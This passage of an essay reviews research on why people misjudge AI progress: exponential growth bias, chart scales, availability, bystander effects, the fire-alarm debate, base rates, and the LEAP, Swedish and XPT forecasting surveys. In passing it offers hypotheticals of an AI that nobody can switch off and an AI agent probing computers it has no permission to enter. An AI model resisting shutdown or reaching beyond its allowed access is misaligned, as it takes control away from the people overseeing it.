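| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% | 0.61 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% | 0.20 |

The bias is therefore stronger when growth is faster and weaker when people hear a doubling time. In the 64-hour example, a person with θ = 0.61 would expect about 5 hours, while a person with θ = 0.20 would expect about 28 hours. METR already reports a doubling time for its time horizons, which should help readers who see it.

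Schonger and Sele also asked students how many infections the country would avoid by cutting daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600. When the question used doubling times instead of growth rates, the median rose to 82,000, less than a tenth of the correct number. People who underestimate growth may also underestimate the benefit of slowing it.

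Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. More than 80% of the students in each group thought most other participants had answered too low.

How well people predict exponential growth from a chart depends partly on the vertical axis. Exponential growth bends upwards on a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, but forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked for the number of cases on day 30. They underestimated most with linear charts whose axis ran to 10,000, so far above the cases shown that the early growth looked almost flat. With logarithmic charts they came close to the right answer for the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day. A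 linear chart that leaves room for very long AI time horizons could hide current growth in the same way.

Logarithmic charts confuse people in other ways. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tested 95 Lithuanian students with curves for three countries. 96% of students with the logarithmic chart correctly chose which of two countries a third would come to resemble, compared with 60% of those with the linear chart. But only 42% could read a value off the logarithmic chart, compared with 86% for the linear one. When students predicted the number of future cases, those with the linear chart guessed too low and those with the logarithmic chart too high.

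### Mathematical training and overconfidence

Education protects people less than one might expect. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between education and accuracy. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues at first found no significant difference between students of computer science and students of foreign languages, but with about two dozen people for each combination of field of study and chart, they could have missed one. They also report that *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), which tested 521 people, found smaller underestimates among those with more mathematical knowledge.

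Technical training may help mostly after someone points out the problem. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave their students two slides on how to read the charts and then repeated the questions. For a prediction whose correct answer was 640, the computer science students who saw linear charts raised their average from 414 to 615, while the language students went from 282 to 406. A graph alone may not help. Levy and Tasoff showed some participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate, from which they could almost read off several answers, but it made no difference, perhaps because those who would have used it were already using calculators.

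People with more training can also be more confident without being more accurate. Before the lesson, the computer scientists rated their confidence at 3.56 out of 5, and the language students rated theirs at 3.02. Lammers and colleagues cite several papers, including Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (2017), as evidence that people who consistently assume linear growth are especially sure of their forecasts. If so, these people are the least likely to look for a correction, even though they need it most.

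### From experiments to AI

None of these experiments asked about AI. There is little research even on infectious disease. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) reports a search of five databases that had found only about a dozen suitable studies by February 2022.

Most participants in these experiments received a series of numbers, a growth rate or a chart. Few members of the public ever see comparable data on AI. Someone who has never heard of a time horizon forecasts from what a chatbot did for her last week, what she reads in the news and how she feels about technology companies, so any error in her forecast does not come from extrapolating time horizons badly. The closest parallel is the Americans who recalled coronavirus case numbers, but they were living through an outbreak whose case numbers were constantly in the news.

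The public's later dates in the LEAP survey are therefore weak evidence of exponential growth bias. They could equally come from a lack of information, or from doubt that tests of AI mean much. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group a list of past time horizons, a second group the list and the doubling time, and a third group neither. If people mainly lack information, the list alone should bring their forecasts forward. If they underestimate compound growth even when they have the list, adding the doubling time should bring their forecasts forward much further. If they distrust the tests, neither should change their forecasts much.

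AI capability also has no agreed unit, and whether growth is exponential depends on the unit. If a time horizon goes from 1 to 2 to 4 hours, it doubles each time, but the number of doublings goes from 0 to 1 to 2, which is linear growth. Neither unit is obviously the right one, and Fithian's results suggest that one doubling can represent much more progress than another. We therefore can't say that a person who expects AI to get "a bit better every year" has made a mathematical mistake unless we know what she is measuring.

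The coronavirus research also doesn't show that correcting forecasts of AI would make people more cautious. Infections are harmful in themselves, so people who raised their estimates of cases had a direct reason to support distancing. A longer time horizon is an increase in ability, which people can use to cure diseases or to break into computers, so a higher forecast wouldn't necessarily alarm them.

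### Extrapolating too far

People can also follow an exponential curve for too long. Schonger and Sele note that most or all real exponential processes have some limit, so an S-curve may be a better model over long periods. Jäckle and Ettensperger's students had to start from 50,000 American cases on 25 March 2020 and double the number every three days, which gives 1.6 million by 9 April. If the doubling continued until early May, the number would exceed the US population. A student who gave a lower figure because she remembered the lockdowns would have looked biased in the results.

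Suppose the hypothetical AI time horizon also has a limit of 16 or 100 hours. It starts at 1 hour and follows a logistic S-curve, doubling about every four months at first.

| Ceiling | 4 months | 8 months | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 2 hours | 4 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 100 hours | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 39 | 98 |
| 16 hours | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 13 | 16 |

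After eight months, the three curves differ by less than the usual uncertainty in such measurements. After two years, the exponential forecast of 64 hours would be almost five times the actual value if the ceiling were 16 hours, and the straight-line forecast of 7 hours would be closer. If the ceiling were 100 hours, the exponential forecast would be only 1.6 times the actual value, while the straight-line forecast would be less than a fifth of it.

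Anyone who expects a slowdown within two years therefore needs a reason to think the ceiling is close, such as a coming shortage of chips, electricity or money. Expecting the doublings to continue also requires a reason, and a stronger one the further ahead the forecast goes. At four years, the exponential forecast is 42 times too high even with the 100-hour ceiling.

Some remedies for exponential growth bias may encourage this opposite error. Students who saw logarithmic charts predicted too many cases. In Schonger and Sele's slower outbreak, the median student who was told the doubling time guessed slightly too high. Lammers and colleagues, and Jäckle and Ettensperger, report how much their step-by-step help raised people's estimates, but a higher estimate is an improvement only if growth continues. People who follow AI closely probably see far more logarithmic charts and doubling times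 than the general public, so they may be more prone to extrapolate too far. That would fit Zvi's worry that some specialists overestimate the speed of change.

Checking forecasts frequently reduces both errors, but not equally. In the hypothetical case, exponential growth would reach 8 hours after a year. If the ceiling were 16 hours, a forecaster who checked then would find 5.6, a 30% shortfall and a fair reason to doubt the exponential. If the ceiling were 100 hours, she would find 7.5 and have almost no warning that growth was about to slow.

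## Why changes without precedent are discounted

Exponential growth bias can mislead people only when they have a trend to extend. Many warnings about AI concern events that have never happened on a large scale, such as an AI system that nobody can switch off, so people have to judge them in some other way. Psychologists have described at least five habits of judgement that might lead people to underestimate such risks, though the classic studies all predate modern AI.

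Suppose a hospital manager reads that criminals may soon use AI agents to shut down hospital computers. She may think this unlikely because she can't recall it ever happening (availability). She may notice odd activity on the network and assume it's a routine fault (normalcy bias). She may picture the attacks happening in the 2040s, in another country (psychological distance), or expect attacks on hospitals but think hers is safer than most (unrealistic optimism). Or she may see that none of her colleagues look worried and decide she needn't worry either. These habits can operate separately. An attack on the hospital across town would give her an example to recall, but she might still believe her own hospital was better protected.

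### Examples that come to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they asked people whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. People tended to choose first, since words like "kitchen" are easier to recall than words like "make", but a typical text contains about twice as many words with K as the third letter.

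Judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind usually serves people well, because common things are generally easier to recall, but it works worst for a danger that has never occurred. *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions* notes that people often see a much higher risk of floods after a recent one, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* adds that people commonly buy insurance only after a disaster. If people treat AI the same way, most will not take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously until one has happened.

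But availability can also make people overestimate a risk. In *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, British respondents overestimated how many avoidable deaths come from injuries, infections, drugs and alcohol, and underestimated how many come from cancer and heart disease. The news may be partly responsible. In the United States, violence causes fewer than 3% of deaths but gets more than two-thirds of media coverage of causes of death. AI takeovers have never happened, but films have shown them vividly for decades. People may therefore overestimate the danger of killer robots and underestimate that of an AI agent that quietly empties bank accounts. We can't tell from availability alone whether people overestimate or underestimate AI risk overall.

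### Psychological distance

An event can be remote because it is far away in time or space, happens to strangers, or is unlikely. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed construal level theory, which holds that people think about remote events more abstractly. In an experiment they published in 1998, students imagined doing activities such as reading a science fiction book either the next day or a year later. Those who imagined doing them the next day tended to describe details such as turning pages, while those who imagined a year later tended to describe purposes such as broadening their horizons.

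AI may seem remote in all four ways. Someone who thinks of it as a matter for 2050 could sincerely agree that it is a grave issue for humanity without ever asking what she would do if her employer replaced her department with AI. However, the theory predicts vaguer thinking, not necessarily less fear, since a vague threat can be more frightening than a specific one.

The evidence for the theory is also weaker than it once looked. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the published experiments, corrected for journals' preference for positive results, and concluded that earlier work had substantially overestimated the effects. An experiment that varied AI arrival dates tests the effect of distance in time more directly than any of this older work does.

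### Optimism about oneself

The psychologist Neil Weinstein introduced the idea of unrealistic optimism in 1980. *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* quotes his definition of it as the belief that bad events are less likely, and good events more likely, to happen to oneself than to others. A person can have this belief about some events and not others, so it isn't a personality trait.

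Surveys of workers show what looks like something very similar. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* found in December 2025 that about 10% of workers were worried about losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, the figures were 3% and 65%. Around the same time, the Philadelphia Fed asked 2,632 employed adults about effects that AI was already having. Of these, 27% agreed that it was affecting their own job and career opportunities, and 62.9% that it was affecting the job market overall. The gap may extend beyond the United States. Ipsos iSay's *Is Your Boss an Algorithm?* (2026) reports that 71% of people globally expect their own future to improve, while 49% expect the economy to improve and 67% expect AI to eliminate jobs.

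These gaps don't prove that anyone is too optimistic. If a firm of 100 people is going to lay off ten of them, all 100 can correctly expect layoffs while each has only a 10% chance of losing their own job. The Boston Fed also asked about worry in one question and about expectations in the other, and the results depend heavily on wording. *What is Work For?* (2026) counts anyone who thinks it at least somewhat likely that AI will replace their job within ten years, and finds that 40% of white-collar workers and 29% of manual and service workers do. Early evidence suggests that white-collar jobs are where automation might occur, so people seem to take some account of their own circumstances when judging their risk.

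A better test would be to ask a representative sample of workers to estimate their own chance of losing their jobs to AI within five years and the share of all workers who will lose theirs in that time. The averages of the two estimates should match. If workers put their own chance at 5% on average and the share at 20%, they would be too optimistic about themselves, too pessimistic about everyone else, or both.

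Weinstein's own method is open to a more technical objection. Participants compare their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely), and researchers treat a negative average as optimism. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ask what would happen if everyone knew their own future. About 6% of British people get lung cancer. Suppose these people choose +3 and the other 94% choose −1. The average is

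0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

which would count as optimism even though everyone has answered sensibly. To balance the rest, the people who will get cancer would have to choose about +16, which the scale does not offer. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for this and similar problems, and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. The idea that people think themselves invulnerable is still one of the most widely accepted in psychology, but it is a shaky basis for claims about AI.

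### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which people filled in questionnaires in a small room while smoke came in through a vent in the wall. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror to see who would report it. *Bystander Apathy* gives the results for three versions:

| People in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
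|---|---|
| One participant | 75% |
| Three participants | 38% (3 of 8 groups) |
| One participant and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If each person in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

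Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, quotes the original paper on the people who stayed put. They all said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, several for artificial smog, and two for a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room.

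Their explanations are good examples of normalcy bias, which has no standard test. A quarter of the people who sat alone also failed to report the smoke. They had no calm companions to reassure them, so normalcy bias might explain some of these cases. Evidence from real disasters is harder to interpret. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant. Some customers there reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving, but Grace is unsure how well supported this explanation is. The equivalent for AI might be an engineer who sees an AI agent probing computers it has no permission to enter and logs it as an ordinary software bug.

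People may also do nothing because they expect somebody else to act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A textbook from Macmillan describes another experiment, in which participants heard what sounded like a person having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went to help within a minute, but of those who believed four others were listening, only 31% tried to help before the seizure ended. Participants couldn't see how the others were reacting, so seeing other people stay calm can't explain the difference. Someone who is worried about AI but assumes the government is dealing with it may be in the same position, and correcting her view of the danger would not change what she does.

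### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the smoke experiment to explain why people put off preparing for AGI. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* makes an argument in four steps:

1. People stay in the smoke because they are afraid of looking foolish, though they mistake this feeling for uncertainty about the fire.
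2. A fire alarm gets them out because everyone then knows that leaving is acceptable.
3. No development in AI, short of AGI itself, will have this effect.
4. People who wait for such a signal will therefore wait until it is too late to do much.

Yudkowsky points out that most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Yet people who stay put when they see smoke will leave when an alarm sounds, which suggests that they need permission to leave more than they need evidence of a fire. Some people feel too unsure to act on a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years. Yudkowsky suggests they imagine that everyone else accepted that figure and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, their doubts are about other people rather than the date.

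Grace thinks this misdescribes fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a ringing alarm, people surrounded by actors still stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until a person in a vest told them to go. She thinks alarms help mostly because they alert people who haven't noticed the fire, such as those who are asleep, and because an authority such as a university insists that everyone leave.

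She also doubts that embarrassment explains as much as Yudkowsky believes. People eagerly share alarms on very little evidence, especially when their own political side shares them. The groups in the experiment also may not have been the ones in error. Three people together have more evidence than one, a person alone may be too easily frightened, and the smoke was harmless.

To show that no advance in AI will settle the matter, Yudkowsky relies partly on history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. If the leading inventors didn't see a breakthrough coming, outsiders had little chance. (Fermi's estimate was alarming enough as it stood, since a 10% chance of a chain reaction, and so perhaps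 of an atomic bomb, was a good reason to prepare.)

Yudkowsky also suspects that experts who call AGI distant have no real model of progress and judge by how hard their work feels with today's tools. At a conference, he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% to 90% on a test of language understanding. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* adds that many people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art or driving as signs that AGI was close. AI systems have since passed these milestones, but there was still no general agreement that AGI was close.

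Grace doesn't predict an alarm for AGI either, but she denies that people need one. Concern normally spreads in small steps: one person mentions a smell of smoke, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Worry about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, grew roughly this way. A few scientists objected to certain experiments, others opposed them throughout, and the field still held the Asilomar conference on the risks. Grace concedes that this process may not be good enough for AI. If AI's abilities double every few months, a debate that takes several years could easily finish too late.

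If Yudkowsky means that worrying about AI will stay embarrassing until AGI arrives, that part of his argument now seems too strong, because people inside the AI companies have since given warnings of their own. Anyone who voices a milder fear than Paul Christiano's can now point out that he sits on OpenAI's board. Grace had suggested that a statement by Stephen Hawking that AI is a problem would be more like a fire alarm than a technical advance such as AlphaGo would be, because a respected person takes responsibility for the judgement. Open warnings from company leaders fit that description at least as well.

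He may still be right that no signal will produce agreement. Mother Jones treated Christiano's view as an outlier, and people who accept it have no obvious way to act on it. The companies whose leaders issue the warnings are also still building more capable AI, like a participant who remarks that the room is filling with smoke and then goes back to his questionnaire. The public could reasonably give more weight to that behaviour than to the warnings.

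### Most predictions of upheaval fail

People who dismiss warnings of rapid AI change may be reasoning well. They have heard many predictions that the world was about to change beyond recognition, most of which were wrong, and they expect the next one to be wrong too. People have made such predictions about AI for decades. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) on the website MetaFilter, one commenter objected that AI had been "ten years away" since before they were born.

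An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, turns this attitude into a number. Suppose that an event has not happened in n years, that it has the same chance of happening every year, and that we started with no idea what that chance was. The probability that it happens within the next m years is then

m / (n + m + 1)

The field of AI got its name in 1956. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the formula gives it a 4/75 chance, or about 5%, of arriving by the end of 2030.

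She also has reason to discount warnings from companies that stand to benefit from them. A company that calls its product powerful enough to endanger the world is also advertising it, and may be inviting regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with. How much a warning should change her estimate of the danger depends on how likely the company would be to issue it if there were no danger. Suppose that likelihood is 60%, compared with 80% if the danger were real. The warning should then raise an initial estimate of 5% to only 6.6%. Actions that cost the company money are more informative. Suppose it gave up a profitable product, which it had a 50% chance of doing if the danger were real but only a 5% chance if it were not. Her estimate should then rise from 5% to about 34%.

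This is a good defence of a low estimate, but a low estimate can still justify a costly precaution. Also, some apparent false alarms were warnings that people heeded. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries banned them. Someone who counts only the disasters that occurred would classify the warning as another failed prediction.

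### Choosing what to compare AI with

The estimate of 5% depends on treating every year since 1956 the same. Someone who thinks that progress comes from computing power might instead count tenfold increases in computing power. If there had been twenty so far and three more were expected by 2030, the same formula would give 3/24, or 12.5%. Other comparisons could change the estimate much more. A person who compares AGI with chess, Go and other feats that once seemed beyond computers will expect far more than someone who compares it with past predictions of upheaval. Neither set of cases is a fair sample, because people draw both from what they happen to remember.

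Powered flight shows how badly a record of failure can mislead. By the end of 1900, a century had passed without it, counting from 1800. Laplace's rule gives a 3/104 chance, or about 3%, of success in the next three years, but the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. A sceptic who predicted every New Year that nobody would fly in the coming twelve months would have been right more than a hundred times and wrong only in 1903. Comparing flight with other problems that engineers were solving at the time would have given a better forecast, but even Wilbur Wright, who knew as much about flight as anyone alive, predicted that it would take fifty years.

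Nuclear power, by contrast, grew much more slowly than forecast. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected more than 1,000 reactors to be running in the country by 2000. Reactor building was growing quickly, so a comparison with other fast-growing technologies supported the forecast. Only about 100 were running in 2000, and a sceptic who had expected the electricity supply to change slowly would have been much closer.

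Expecting continuity was therefore a mistake about aeroplanes and sensible about reactors, and nobody could have told the two cases apart from base rates alone. The number of people who had to cooperate is a more useful difference. Two brothers could build an aeroplane, but building 1,000 reactors required power companies, banks, regulators and neighbours to agree to each one. Two examples picked with hindsight can't establish a rule, but it is worth asking how many people would have to cooperate for each AI risk to occur. A criminal with a capable AI agent needs nobody's agreement to attack a hospital, so a long record of continuity should not reassure the hospital's manager much. Mass unemployment would require a great many employers to reorganise their work, and history gives more support to expecting that kind of change to be gradual.

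## When people expect advanced AI, and how such forecasts have fared

If people discount changes without precedent, most should expect the more dramatic developments in AI to come late or never, and most people in Sweden do. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 adults there between June and October 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* Of those who answered each question, 71.6% said that AI would never do all types of jobs as well as people, and 66.1% said that superintelligent machines beyond human control would never exist. But 82.6% expected AI to produce major medical breakthroughs.

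People who expect advanced AI to be a long way off are mistaken only if it arrives sooner than they expect. Since 2022, several groups have made forecasts about AI with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check some of the forecasts.

### What Swedes expect

Fors Connolly and colleagues, sociologists at Umeå University, invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take a survey, and about a quarter replied, online or on paper. People interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. For each of six developments, respondents first chose whether AI "will" or "will not" lead to it. Those who chose "will" then picked the period in which they expected it to happen.

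| Development | Within 5 years | In 6–10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 22.1% | 35.2% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 9.0% | 18.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 6.5% | 13.7% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 12.9% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 3.1% | 6.4% | 24.5% | 66.1% |
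| AI does all jobs as well as humans | 4.8% | 8.3% | 15.2% | 71.6% |

More than half of the respondents expected medical breakthroughs within ten years, so these answers don't look like a general belief in slow change. About 28% expected a major rise in unemployment in that time, twice the share who expected AI to be able to do every job by then. Many Swedes evidently think AI can do serious damage without being nearly as capable as a person.

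"Never" also makes them sound surer than they may have been. The questionnaire offered no way to express doubt, and the researchers counted every "will not" as never. A person who saw a 40% chance that AI would one day do every job would presumably have ticked "will not", along with people who thought it impossible.

The wording of the question about jobs probably matters too. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of every occupation being fully automated only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer together. The Swedish question resembles the one about occupations, and Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect this wording made their respondents more sceptical. They did not try a second wording, so the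 size of any effect in Sweden is unknown.

They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into groups by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 46.7% of the sample, were optimists. Nearly all of them expected medical breakthroughs, 60% expected better living standards, and only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Another 42.2% were ambivalent. Most of them also expected medical breakthroughs, but between 65% and 70% expected each of three harms: mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11.2% were sceptics, who expected little from AI, good or bad. None of them thought it would raise living standards, and 8% thought it would cause mass unemployment. So only about one in nine Swedes resembles the person in the usual argument, who is calm because she thinks AI will not change much.

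Education was the strongest predictor of which group Swedish respondents belonged to. Those with some post-secondary education had 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, and 1.69 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalent. But among people who expected a given development, education did not correlate significantly with when they expected it. People who said they knew more about AI expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later, although the correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in dates.

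### How LEAP compares the public with experts

The Swedish survey had no experts to compare the public with. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves of LEAP, a panel that collects numerical forecasts from both groups. The 339 experts who took part included leading computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

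Most surveys pay participants the same amount whatever they answer. LEAP ties part of the reward to accuracy through a proper scoring rule, which pays people best on average if they report what they really believe. A common one is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is smallest when she states p = 0.3. She gains nothing by exaggerating.

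LEAP's public sample is unusual because the institute recruited people who had already worked hard on its earlier forecasting projects, some of which lasted weeks. It then gave more weight to under-represented groups so that the sample matches the US population in age, sex, race, income, education and party. This weighting can't remove the difference between people who enjoy forecasting and people who would never sign up for it. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, so their answers are probably more considered than those in a telephone poll. To check whether careless answers explained the results, Murphy and colleagues compared participants who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

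The expert sample is also skewed toward people with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI. They made up 28% of the experts who responded, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving them less weight made no meaningful difference to the results.

Across the first three waves, the median member of the public predicted less progress than the median expert in 71% of comparable forecasts and more in 21%. In the rest, the two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable. The table gives some of the larger gaps, along with one from spring 2026. FrontierMath, in the first row, is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains.

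| Forecast | Public median | Expert median |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 50% | 75% |
| Share of US work hours that use generative AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| Share of revenue from new US drugs in 2040 that comes from drugs AI discovered | 15% | 25% |
| AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 |

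Even the public expects substantial change. Driverless cars made 0.27% of ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, so the public's forecast of 12% implies a 44-fold increase. Expert and public forecasts also overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen expert is only 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public.

#### A slowdown after 2026

When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's measure was 1.5 hours for any model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median member of the public expected it to reach 3 hours by the end of the year and the median expert expected 3.4, so both groups expected it to at least double in about eight months.

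If the horizon then kept growing by the same number of hours every eight months, it would reach 8 hours in spring 2029 on the public's figures and autumn 2028 on the experts'. Both groups' median forecasts are later than that. People with ordinary exponential growth bias extend a straight line, but these forecasts fall below the line, as the pollution forecasts of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants did. Perhaps people expected AI to reach a limit soon after 2026. They may also have answered the two questions separately, without noticing what their answers implied together. The median answers to the two questions could also come from different people, which only the individual answers would show.

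#### AI's place in history

The institute has asked respondents twice, about nine months apart, how AI's impact by 2040 will rank against that of past technologies. They answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

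Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rating of how much AI will matter rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed over those nine months of rapid progress, rising from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between the public and experts widened slightly. Many individual ratings changed more than these averages, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

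#### The 2030 scenarios

One widely repeated LEAP result came from a question that panelists could easily misread. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the LEAP panel would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues at first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

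Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it comes, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to say so anyway. Her best forecast of the vote is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

which is higher than her probability. Someone else could give the same answer for entirely different reasons. At least one panelist later said that he had answered the simpler question about probability, and he was probably not alone.

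The institute corrected its report, which now gives the result as the average expert's prediction that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But the new wording cannot show which question each person answered. One of the same critics also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, because in it AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Someone who expected almost no progress had no slower scenario to choose. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

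Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used three similar scenarios but asked respondents directly for the probability of each. Economists on average gave a combined probability of 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. The median respondent in each of the five groups, including the general public, expected substantial advances in AI by 2030.

They expected much less change in the economy. The median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-term forecasts. Experts expected growth of only around 4% even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Many respondents therefore seem to expect AI to improve rapidly while economic growth stays within Karnofsky's "business as usual". Researchers would miss this combination if they asked only whether the future will look much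 like the present, or only how capable AI will become.

### Surveys in which the public does not lag

The public and AI researchers give similar dates for the arrival of AI that can perceive and feel. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about such AI in May 2024. Some respondents estimated the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Both groups' medians were 2030 for 10% and 2050 for 50%. For 90%, the public's median was 2075 and the researchers' was 2100.

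Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, and again the public did not expect slower near-term progress than the researchers did. The public's median probability that AI would have such experiences by 2034 was 30%, compared with 25% for the researchers. For 2100, the public's median was lower, at 60% to the researchers' 70%.

But people who had to name a year could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts earlier. When the survey asked separately for the chance that AI would never have subjective experience, the public's median was 25% and the researchers' was 10%. In Sweden, "never" was the most common answer to the hardest questions, so offering that option may explain part of the difference between the surveys.

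Americans gave much earlier dates still in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, their median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years, or by 2028. In the 2024 survey, both the public and the researchers gave 2050 as the date for a 50% chance. Forecasts can evidently depend more on how a question describes the technology, and what answers it allows, than on who is answering.

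Neither survey directly contradicts LEAP, because an AI system could feel pain without being able to write software, or the reverse. People may also judge whether a machine has feelings by how it talks, and chatbots already talk fluently. But the results do show that the public doesn't think every AI development is far off.

### How the forecasts of 2022 fared

None of these surveys shows who is right. The longest record that can show this is from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to an account Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Alongside the tournament, the institute asked college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, some of the same questions.

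By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned tests of AI. Three were about performance on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. An AI system did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes.

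| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One result with a 9% forecast would prove little, but four unlikely results together are harder to attribute to chance. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives odds of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. These figures treat the outcomes as independent, which they weren't, because faster progress in language models would raise all the scores at once. Participants may have made one large mistake about language models that affected all four forecasts.

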